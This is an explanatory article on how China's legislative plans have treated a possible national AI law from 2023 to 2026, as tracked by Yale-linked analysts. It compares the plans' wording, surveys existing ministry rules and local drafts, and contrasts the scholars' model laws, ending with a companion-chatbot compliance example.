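# China's planned AI law on the legislative agenda, as tracked by Yale's Paul Tsai China Center

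## Who at Yale follows China's AI lawmaking, and how should a legislative plan be read?

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules, most of them from ministries and agencies, and has no single national AI law. Since 2023, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the National People's Congress (NPC, its legislature) have mentioned AI legislation in their published work plans. By early November 2026, neither had published an official draft. The plans are therefore much of the evidence on whether such a law is coming, but they are easy to misread because an entry may refer to a finished bill or only to a topic that officials intend to study.

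The legislative plans are published in Chinese, so English-language readers depend on a few people who translate and annotate them. Several of those people have worked at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center.

### The center and its fellows

Paul Gewirtz, a Yale law professor, founded the center in 1999 as the China Law Center. It took its present name after a $30 million gift in 2016. Technology policy is one of several areas it works on. Yale Law School's *Lecture Programs and Other Academic Opportunities* describes joint projects with Chinese universities, officials and civil society on matters such as judicial reform and criminal justice, as well as dialogues between former senior officials from the United States and China.

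Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, founded China Law Translate, a website that began as a community project and offers open-source English translations and analysis of Chinese laws. In China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015), Daum, who then worked for Yale in Beijing, said translation was needed more than ever, even though many more foreign scholars and Chinese lawyers could by then read both languages. He also comments on AI, including in The Wire China's interview *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025).

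Other fellows come to the subject from technology policy. Before joining the center, Karman Lucero worked on AI law and policy at Microsoft's government affairs office and on AI's social effects at the Data & Society Research Institute, according to DigiChina's undated profile, *Karman Lucero*. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at both the center and the think tank New America, studies China's domestic technology regulation and the geopolitics of data. Graham Webster, then at the center, was one of the four translators of the State Council's 2017 AI development plan (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*).

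The detailed English record of the AI law's listings on the legislative agenda is on NPC Observer, a website about China's legislature that Changhao Wei founded in October 2016 and still edited in 2026. Posts about those listings are hard to find under the center's own name or at China Law Translate.

*About NPC Observer Monthly* (Wei, 2025) identifies Wei, its editor, as a fellow of the center and describes the site's reporting as independent. The biography accompanying Table.Media's interview with Wei, *The People's Congress has never rejected anything*, describes the site as part of Wei's project at the center. In May 2026, Wei announced in *NPC Observer Monthly* (Wei, 2026) that the fellowship, which began in 2021, would end in July. The site, which predates the fellowship, would continue with slower and less extensive coverage. Its readings of the plans are best taken as Wei's own, not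 as positions of the center.

### Three ranks of Chinese norms

The legal texts promised in a plan can differ in rank. Laws rank just below the constitution, and only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass them. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue rules, which rank lower still. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on most AI rules. A lower-ranking text may not contradict a higher-ranking one.

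The legislature enforces that order, at least against local bodies. Citizens and organizations may ask the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff for drafting and reviewing bills, to check a lower norm against higher ones. They submitted 6,705 requests in 2025. In one example Wei gives, a provincial high court had issued a document letting judges restart the statutory deadline for closing a case whenever the parties changed. The Commission replied that only the national legislature may make rules on litigation, and the court repealed the document. The other cases Wei highlights involve cities, so they show little about how hard the Commission would press a central ministry.

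China still has no top-rank law on AI. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) found no "first-tier" national law tailored to AI, only a variety of "lower-tier" measures. A comprehensive AI law would be one national statute with general rules for AI across technologies and sectors. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* associates this "horizontal approach" with the European Union's AI Act. Targeted rules are separate measures, mostly from ministries and agencies, that each cover one technology, service or risk. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* argues that this method lets regulators react faster.

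### From the five-year plan to the vote

The full NPC has about 2,950 delegates and meets once a year, in March. Most laws therefore come from its Standing Committee, which has about 170 members and typically meets every two months, according to Wei's slides in *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (2022).

Each Standing Committee since 1993 has adopted a five-year legislative plan for its term, which the Communist Party's central leadership must approve. The current plan, dated 7 September 2023, runs to the end of the term in 2028. NPC Observer (2023) translated it in full. Category I has 79 draft laws "for which the conditions are relatively ripe" and which the drafters plan to submit during the term. Category II has 51 more, which they should work on without delay and submit once conditions are ripe. Category III lists about a dozen broad areas instead of titled bills, such as data ownership and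 internet governance, where officials still have to work out which laws are necessary and feasible. The plan names the body responsible for each titled project, most often the State Council. AI has no titled project, but it is mentioned in a closing paragraph of Category I that leaves room for unlisted bills in several fields.

In a separate analysis, NPC Observer (2023) calculated that the previous two congresses reviewed, on average, about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of their Category II projects. At the same rates, the current congress would review roughly 59 of its 79 Category I projects and 13 of its 51 Category II projects by 2028. The share of projects that became law is lower. The plan does not bind the legislature, and Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, called it "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment. Its closing paragraph still deserves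 some weight, because a similar paragraph in the previous plan named defense and national security among other fields, and a fair number of laws on those two followed. NPC Observer reads the plan as giving an AI bill the same priority as a Category I project if one is put forward, without assuring that one will be.

Two annual plans set out which items on this long list are scheduled for the year. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both of the 2026 plans came out on 11 May.

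The State Council's plan covers the regulations that the cabinet will make itself and the bills that it will send to the Standing Committee. The verb used for a bill shows how soon the cabinet expects to send it. If the cabinet will "submit" a bill, it expects to finish the draft and hand it over that year. If it will "prepare to submit" one, drafting continues and the handover may well come later. English versions blur this distinction. National Law Review's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* listed a draft AI law and a revised Trademark Law that "are prepared to be submitted", which sounds as if both drafts were finished, but the Chinese phrase means that they were still being prepared. A year earlier, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft AI law "will be submitted" for review in 2023, but no draft appeared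 that year or in the three that followed.

Bills listed with the same weaker verb can progress at different speeds. The Trademark Law revision and the AI law both had that wording in 2024, but a draft of the trademark revision came out for public comment in December 2025, when the AI law still had none. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) noted that the Trademark Law was missing from the cabinet's 2026 list, then added a correction from Wei that it was in the Standing Committee's plan. The cabinet had probably already passed the bill on and had no more drafting to do. Because a bill can disappear from one plan when it advances, anyone following it has to read both.

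The Standing Committee's plan has finer grades. The Council of Chairpersons, the 16-member group that steers the committee, approves it. According to NPC Observer (2024), the 2024 plan listed 16 bills for continued review, meaning that the legislature already had the text, and assigned those still pending to particular sessions. It listed another 23 bills for a first review and 23 preparatory projects, which NPC Observer calls "backup projects". These are bills that will most likely pass eventually but were unlikely to come before the committee in 2024. The last grade was subjects for research with no bill title attached, which included AI that year. The 2026 plan, according to Wei, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, followed by a number of preparatory projects.

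China's legislature may still take up a bill that its annual plan omits. The 2024 plan expressly left room for bills that it did not list, and priorities can shift within a year. According to an article by Wei listed on The Diplomat's *China legislature* page, since 2020 the NPC has adopted more and more bills without prior notification.

The Standing Committee usually publishes a draft bill after its first reading and invites comments for about a month; in spring 2026 it was taking comments on six bills until 29 May. The Legislation Law, which governs how China makes laws, normally requires three readings, though a bill with broad agreement can go to a vote after one or two. A few bills of fundamental importance go on to the full NPC in March. Bills seldom fail at the vote, as the headline of Wei's Table.Media interview suggests. They stall earlier, in the ministries or while waiting for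 a place on the agenda, so the grades in the plans matter more than they would in a parliament that votes bills down.

### Why a delegate bill counts for less

News outlets regularly report that members of the NPC have proposed an AI law. Such a delegate bill is weaker evidence than any entry in a plan, because it doesn't need the agreement of the cabinet or the Standing Committee. A delegation or any group of 30 delegates, about 1% of the membership, can introduce one at the March session.

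Delegates introduced 226 bills in 2026, the fewest in at least two decades, and Wei suspects the reason is stricter quality control before submission. Of the 222 that asked for legislation, 119 concerned projects already in the five-year plan, so even a popular bill often supports work already under way instead of starting something new. The NPC's special committees receive the bills, ask the relevant ministries for their views, and report back at the end of the year.

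Official responses to delegates' proposals tend to be polite and slow. Wei (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, describes the response to a proposed law promoting the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying craft. Regulators agreed with the delegates in principle but noted that the industry was still young and had no mature foreign model to follow. They preferred to start with lower-level rules where the need was urgent, and the committee concurred and recommended more research. Occasionally a committee commits to more. After delegates submitted three bills on agricultural insurance, the responsible committee promised to push for a place in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan. The AI law was among the recurring proposals on which Wei found no meaningful update in the 2025 reports.

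### A listing that became law, and one that did not

The Degrees Law, on academic degrees, moved up through the legislative plan's categories in order. The plan for the 2018–2023 term listed it in Category II, and the term ended before the law was finished, although the public had seen a draft. In September 2023 the new five-year plan moved it to Category I and noted that the State Council had already submitted the bill. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan listed it among the pending bills, and the committee adopted the law on 26 April 2024, less than eight months after the move to Category I. The 2024 plan was published twelve days after the adoption but had received preliminary approval the previous December, so a published annual plan can lag behind events.

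For years, the Cultural Industry Promotion Law looked at least as promising as the Degrees Law. A 2014 Party decision had expressly required such a law, the old plan listed it in Category I, and two drafts went out for public comment in 2019. But two ministries were still revising the text in October 2022, and the new plan moved it down to Category II in 2023, according to NPC Observer. Party backing and a published draft had not been enough to keep it in Category I. The Degrees Law differed in that the cabinet had already submitted the bill to the legislature, which an outsider could have checked in September 2023.

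## What have the plans said about an AI law since 2023?

The State Council named a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the title and kept one general line on AI legislation, and in 2026 it pledged to speed up "comprehensive" legislation, again without listing a bill. The NPC Standing Committee's five-year plan and its annual plans for 2024 to 2026 do not list an AI law by title. They mention only AI's "healthy development", and the annual plans use almost the same sentence each year.

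### 2023: a title on the cabinet's longer list

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for that year on 6 June. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), an annex to the plan, has two lists of bills. The first has 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit that year, with a drafting body for each. The second has 34 bills that it was only preparing to submit, written as a single sentence with no drafting bodies. The draft AI law is 25th in the second list, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law.

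*Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) lists seven of the bills in that sentence, including the National Parks Law and a revised Foreign Trade Law, among the laws passed in 2025. Nine others were still on the cabinet's "prepare to submit" list in 2026, including the two listed immediately before and after the AI law. Even the stronger list did not set a firm timetable. A social assistance law that the cabinet meant to submit in 2023 was on that list again in 2025.

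English-language coverage differed on whether the plan called for preparing a draft or submitting one. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) correctly reported that the cabinet was "preparing a draft" for review. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023) mistakenly reported that the plan included the submission of a draft, as did Global Times.

Three months later, the Standing Committee's five-year plan left out the title. It listed the pharmacists law in Category I and the radio and television law in Category II, while AI appeared in a phrase in the closing paragraph of Category I. In NPC Observer's translation, that paragraph allows for bills to "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence", which the committee may take up "at the appropriate time". The plan gives no reason for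 the omission. The legislature's plans have used "healthy development" as their standard phrase ever since, and the cabinet adopted it in 2025.

### 2024: the two bodies use different language

The Standing Committee released its annual plan for 2024 on 8 May, and the cabinet released its own on 9 May, according to the State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024).

The cabinet again listed a draft AI law as a preparatory project (Geopolitechs, 2024), outside the 21 bills that it intended to submit. The legislature's own plan for that year did not name an AI law, but in July Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of its Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at an internet law conference in Beijing.

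None of the 39 bills that the Standing Committee scheduled for review in 2024 was an AI law, and NPC Observer reads the plan as directing only research on the subject. The Chinese text of the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024) lists AI under preparatory projects. The verb directly before the AI item does mean "study", so NPC Observer's translation is fair, but the paragraph's closing clause, which applies to every item in it, also calls for drafting. It directs the relevant bodies to press on with both research and drafting, and provides for the committee to schedule review as circumstances allow.

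In its plan, the State Council said only that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law for review, but some readers took this as a deadline. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the State Council would submit the draft in 2024, but it did not do so that year. The law firm's note also mentions a model law that Chinese universities and legal institutes published on 16 April 2024. That text was a scholars' draft with no official standing, though it could easily be mistaken for the bill in the State Council's plan.

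### 2025: the title disappears

The cabinet's 2025 plan no longer named an AI law, although secondary accounts leave this unclear. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills to submit and 25 that the cabinet was preparing to submit, and AI is in neither group. The only remaining mention of AI legislation is a short sentence, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, that commits the cabinet to advancing "legislative work" on AI's healthy development.

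Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That is correct but understates the change, since the bill had been dropped from the list. Its removal doesn't prove that work had stopped. The public version of the plan is marked as abridged, and the cabinet told ministries to keep studying omitted projects that they were already researching.

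The new wording also did not specify what kind of text would result, because in Chinese official usage "legislation" covers regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, as well as laws. The 2025 plan has a similar sentence about advancing legislation on outward investment, which also gives no title. A year later, that project had become a State Council regulation with three named drafting bodies, and it did not need a vote in the legislature.

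The legislature's position hardly changed. In March 2025, Cao (2025) reported in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* that the NPC Standing Committee would step up research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data. The committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), finalized on 18 April, kept AI among the preparatory projects.

Then in June there seemed to be a bill. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) dates the motion to 17 June and attributes the announcement to the Standing Committee. The proposed law would support innovation through state funding and favorable financial policies. The database lists the motion as an act of the legislature that is "under deliberation".

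The motion was only a delegate bill. Special committees deliberate on such bills, which may explain the label, though Wei found nothing new on the AI law in the committees' 2025 reports. Delegates submitted 269 bills at the March 2025 session by Zhao's count (268 by Wei's), and many concerned projects that were not in any plan. According to Zhao's report, 50 legislative items were in an annual or five-year plan, and another 27 had already been adopted or were before the legislature.

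The Standing Committee's next plan lists 15 bills for continued review in 2026, and none of them concerns AI. If the committee had begun reviewing an AI bill of its own in June 2025 and had not finished, that bill would be on the list.

### 2026: "comprehensive" legislation without a listed bill

On 9 March 2026, Zhao Leji told the full NPC that the Standing Committee would "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". He had just listed many laws that the committee would "formulate" or "revise" during the year, but for AI he offered only research. *外媒关注中国高质量立法,今年将加强重点领域、新兴领域、涉外领域立法* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, as calling AI legislation a difficult problem worldwide.

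Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation and introduce regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). She gave no deadline for an AI law. The justice ministry coordinates the cabinet's legislative plan and reviews other ministries' drafts, so its minister is well placed to know what is ready. Yet when the plan appeared in May, even the airspace regulations were listed as still in preparation, outside the 24 that the cabinet intended to make or revise in 2026.

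Both annual plans came out on 11 May. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) kept AI among the preparatory projects. In a new sentence in the preface to its plan, the cabinet pledged to improve AI governance and speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development. In China IP Law Update's translation, the plan then lists 14 bills to submit and 28 being prepared for submission, but no AI law.

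The preface also calls for better legislation on matters that AI systems have in common, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. The State Council was thus planning more targeted rules alongside the comprehensive legislation, without specifying which would come first. In an interview that July for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took the two plans as a sign that work on AI legislation was advancing. But he described China's path as one of separate laws and rules first and a unified AI law once conditions were ripe. On that reading, comprehensive legislation was the eventual goal, and the plan's use of the term gives little indication of when it would come.

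Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng described the plan in more guarded terms than its preface did. At a press conference in May, Wu spoke of speeding up the "study and advancement" of comprehensive AI legislation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Wu used a plainer verb, "formulate", for the regulations on a unified national market, which do appear on the cabinet's list.

Officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's economic planning agency, also spoke publicly about the AI law on 31 July and 3 November. By early November there was still no official draft.

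### How the wording changed

The Chinese texts can be used to tell real changes from differences in translation. The table gives each plan's release date, except for the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, for which it gives the date of final approval.

| Date | Body and document | Wording on AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | State Council, 2023 plan | 人工智能法草案 ("draft AI law") | Prepare to submit |
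| 7 September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year plan, in NPC Observer | 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展 ("advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of AI") | No titled project; closing paragraph of Category I |
| 8 May 2024 | NPC Standing Committee, 2024 plan | 研究……人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 ("study … legislative projects on the healthy development of AI") | Preparatory, untitled |
| 9 May 2024 | State Council, 2024 plan, in China IP Law Update | "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (English version) | Prepare to submit |
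| 18 April 2025 | NPC Standing Committee, 2025 plan | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 ("legislative projects on the healthy development of AI") | Preparatory, untitled |
| 14 May 2025 | State Council, 2025 plan | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI") | In the text only; on neither list of bills |
| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee work report, in Chen and colleagues | 加强人工智能等领域立法研究 ("strengthen legislative research in AI and other fields") | Statement of intent, no listing |
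| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee, 2026 plan | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 (same wording as 2025) | Preparatory, untitled |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council, 2026 plan, in Legal Daily | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 ("speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI") | In the preface only; on neither list of bills |

The cabinet's language grew stronger between 2025 and 2026, adding "speed up" and "comprehensive". "Comprehensive" matters more because it points to a general statute, whereas the 2025 sentence could have described almost any rule on AI. But the bill's position is weaker than in 2023 and 2024, when it had a title and a place on a legislative list, even if it was the slower list. The 2026 wording gives a clearer idea of the kind of legislation the cabinet wants, but it is weaker evidence that a draft is close.

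The legislature's language barely changed. The word "study" appeared before the AI item in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024 the same verb also introduced a comprehensive law on finance, which moved to the list for first review the following year. The verb was probably dropped because of that move, rather than because work on the AI law had advanced from research to drafting. The closing clause on research and drafting is the same in all three plans.

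The finance law's jump shows that an untitled subject can become a scheduled bill within a year. Titled preparatory projects also advance. Of the 22 in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, 11 were on the lists for first or continued review in 2026, including the Trademark Law revision and a medical security law. AI's unchanged place therefore can't be explained by saying that nothing in its category advances.

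The 2026 annual plan added agricultural protection and promotion to the sentence that mentions AI. A committee had promised to seek a place for this subject after delegates submitted bills on agricultural insurance. It was new to the annual plan and entered at the level AI had held since 2024.

Both 2026 plans also made a change that could help an AI bill. Each has a passage that leaves room for unlisted projects in certain fields, and each added to those fields the development of "new quality productive forces", an official phrase for growth driven by advanced technology. Neither had this wording in 2025. An AI law would easily fit it, so the Standing Committee could take up a bill during the year without first listing it in the plan. The phrase could also cover many other bills, so on its own it is weak evidence that an AI bill is coming.

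The legislature has already passed some AI provisions as part of the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee's plans had listed that amendment by title for two years without any mention of AI.

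## What would a single law add to the rules China already has?

A single law could do things that ministries' rules cannot. It could require a permit before a company develops risky AI, set fines in the tens of millions of yuan, make a company prove it was not at fault when its AI causes harm, and settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The best public evidence of what the law might contain is a handful of drafts by Chinese scholars. None is the government's, and they differ on several of these points.

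The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 to add an article on AI, Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and other key technologies, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It puts no duty on companies that build or sell AI systems. Most AI-specific duties are in rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies.

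### The targeted rules

| In force since | Subject | Issuing bodies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other agencies | Let users turn off personalized recommendations; no unfair price discrimination |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | CAC and two ministries | Label synthetic media; verify users' identities |
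| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services | CAC and six other agencies | Use lawful training data; moderate output; handle complaints |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling of AI content | CAC and three other agencies | Put a visible label on content and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| 15 July 2026 | Services that imitate human personality | CAC and four other agencies | Assess safety before launch; prevent dependence; protect minors |

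Besides news feeds, the first set covers search results, online shopping and algorithms that make dispatch decisions, which Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) list among its subjects in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. It also introduced a requirement that a provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people file it with the regulator and assess its security. Later rules build on this requirement, and the deep synthesis rules extend the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service.

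The generative AI measures came within months of ChatGPT's release. The CAC substantially revised its April 2023 draft before the final version took effect, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a Stanford project's collection of expert comments. China Law Translate has translated the final text into English.

Early evidence on the labelling rules is mixed. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), a university team says hidden labels helped it trace a cross-border fake news story in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 hours for such work before. This is a single case, reported second-hand, and the newspaper also found plenty of unlabelled AI content in short videos and livestreams.

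The newest rules, which five agencies released on 10 April 2026, cover services that simulate human personality to offer the public sustained emotional interaction, according to Jiang (2026) in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. With no AI law to build on, the agencies cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their basis, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe other measures from about the same time, including ethics review measures from ten agencies and a CAC draft on digital humans, which are virtual characters that look human.

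### What ministries' rules cannot do

The low rank of all five limits what they can contain. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a permit requirement by issuing a rule. A 2021 State Council instruction generally caps fines that exist only in a ministry's rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's life or health. The maximum fines in the April 2026 measures match these caps, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

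The same limit applies to copyright. The generative AI measures forbid providers from infringing intellectual property rights when they train models, but the Copyright Law has no provision on training. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Procuratorate Daily, said judges may use the measures as a guide to a developer's duty of care and to industry standards, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether training infringed a copyright. Some publishers now print a warning on the copyright page against AI training, though its legal effect is unsettled.

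A State Council regulation can create permits, set larger fines and add exceptions to copyright without a vote in the legislature. Reversing the burden of proof does require one, because the Civil Code lets courts presume fault only where a law provides for it.

The Supreme People's Court has already settled many practical questions about AI without changing the law. Its guidance on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, applies existing statutes to AI, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in CCTV News' *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Under the guidance, a company is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and developers who release free open-source AI can be exempt because they do not control later uses. Anyone who makes a digital human from a real person's face or voice needs that person's consent. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller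 share liability according to their responsibility, or equally if a court cannot separate their shares.

### Local drafts as a testing ground

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. Many more were in progress in 2026, and all of those named in Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) were still drafts in mid-October. Guangzhou's was closest to passing, with a third review due soon. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first review, while Hangzhou and Guangdong province had only consulted the public.

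These drafts still have "promotion" in their titles, but they regulate more than the 2022 texts did. They gather the national duties on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling into one document. They keep the earlier division by risk, under which high-risk uses need an assessment beforehand and lower-risk ones mainly need disclosure. Some go further than the ministries have. Jiangsu's draft would let people demand an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them in health care, finance, justice and public administration. Hangzhou's would guard against companies using AI as a pretext for layoffs.

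Hangzhou also wants to make it easier to train models. According to *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (Huang, 2026), the city's draft has the country's first separate chapter on open-source AI and proposes flexible supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data. A city can decide how strictly its officials enforce the rules, but it cannot change the Copyright Law. People working on the local drafts told Outlook that liability and the ownership of training data needed national rules.

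Local provisions sometimes spread. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards. Provisions that many local drafts share, such as grading AI by risk, are therefore reasonable candidates for a national law.

### Who wrote the scholars' drafts

The first draft came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, in August 2023. The team's leader, Zhou Hui, is deputy director of CASS's research office on internet and information law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) provides the full English text. Version 2.0, from April 2024, had contributors from 20 institutions, including some who advise the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese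 experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

A group that included several law schools produced a rival text in March 2024. The translated title page of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* lists Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law among the drafters. The translation's web page at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", but the subtitle identifies it as a scholars' draft.

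The newest draft is from Zhejiang University, whose researchers released version 1.0 around the start of October 2026. They cut it from 174 articles to 99 over about six months, visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). While drafting it, they also worked on two of Hangzhou's local regulations.

Contact with officials gives such drafts some weight, but does not make them reliable guides to the bill. Graham Webster, introducing the DigiChina forum, recalled that a CASS team produced a draft personal information law in 2005 after a government office asked it to work on one. The project then stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021, because both the technology and the surrounding law had changed.

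### Where the drafts differ

The CASS model law would make a new National AI Office responsible for developing and managing AI. It would write rules, organize standards, receive complaints and punish violations. At present, the CAC works with a different group of agencies on each set of rules. Other departments would keep their own responsibilities under the model law, so some overlap would remain.

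The main tool in the CASS draft is a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit before anyone develops or provides them. An applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had qualified staff, safety controls and an emergency plan. The office would check the application documents within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting them. Providers of other AI products and services would only have to file basic information within 10 working days of starting the service. Version 2.0 also combines a negative list with filing.

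The draft does not specify what would be on the list, although the list's effect depends almost entirely on that. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, called the draft "hazy" on which capabilities count as high-risk and noted that it does not explain how the list would relate to existing ethics reviews. A short list could leave most companies with little more than paperwork, while a long one could mean that much of the industry needs the office's approval.

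The law schools' draft pays special attention to "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Zhejiang's draft instead grades a system's ability to act on four levels, its reliability on four, and the impact of its task on three. Regulators would then check whether the three grades fit together. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the theory behind the draft, gave Red Star News the example of a system that can operate continuously but cannot reliably detect abnormal situations. Such a system would be a poor match for a task that affects people's physical safety, whatever its category. The draft would ban some uses at any level.

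On paper, the grid is more precise than a list, but it is probably harder to apply. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test a system's reliability and how large a gap would count as a mismatch. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A test that officials must repeat for each version and use of a system could easily bring those complaints back.

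Foundation models are large models that can serve many different applications. The CASS draft would require their developers to manage security risks, set up an independent supervisory body with mostly outside members, and publish an annual social responsibility report. Zhou saw this as a sign that Chinese experts shared some of the international concern about advanced AI, but noted that the draft doesn't define a foundation model. Sun starts from the view that danger comes from a mismatch between a system and its task, not from the system's power. On that view, a model's size alone would be a weak reason for extra duties.

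**Liability.** Under the CASS draft, a developer or provider that breached its duties and harmed someone's personal rights would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault. The law schools' draft sets out situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable. The Zhejiang team has yet to settle how its assessments would fit with existing liability rules.

The scholars' drafts differ most sharply on copyright. The CASS draft would require developers to respect intellectual property and has no exception for training, though it encourages the state to explore new arrangements. The law schools' draft would allow training on copyrighted material in most cases and protect works that people create with AI's help, according to CSET. A later academic proposal recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's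 AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*. Because the scholars disagree so much, their drafts are poor evidence of what an official bill would do about copyright.

*人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought Zhou Hui together with the two law professors. The journal's editors noted that most scholars by then wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

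### Example: a companion chatbot

If a company in Shanghai launches an app in which adults chat with an AI "partner" that remembers their lives and comforts them, the April 2026 measures apply directly. Latham & Watkins stresses that these measures add to the earlier rules rather than replace them.

Before launch, the company must assess the app's safety and send the report to the Shanghai office of the CAC. It must do this again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It may also have to file its algorithm under the 2022 rules. The 2023 rules require identity checks, lawful training data, content moderation and a complaints process. App stores must confirm that the company has completed the safety assessment and filing before they list the app.

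Once the app is running, the company must make clear that users are talking to an AI, remind them after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without the chatbot trying to keep them talking. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It generally needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from the chats. It may not offer a virtual partner to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other kinds of companion.

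The rules are less clear if the company rents its underlying model from another developer. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that the measures don't define the regulated parties well enough and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. The CASS model law already makes a similar distinction. The company running the app would be the "provider", and the company that trained the model would be a "developer" with its own duties, including helping the provider comply.

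Under the CASS draft, the company's obligations would then depend on whether companion chatbots were on the negative list. If they were, the company would need a permit before it began development and would have to make sure a human could take over at any time. It would need a new permit if a change in its users changed the risks. If chatbots were not on the list, the company could file its information up to 10 working days after launch. It would still have to test the app's security first, and any separate national rules on safety assessment would continue to apply.

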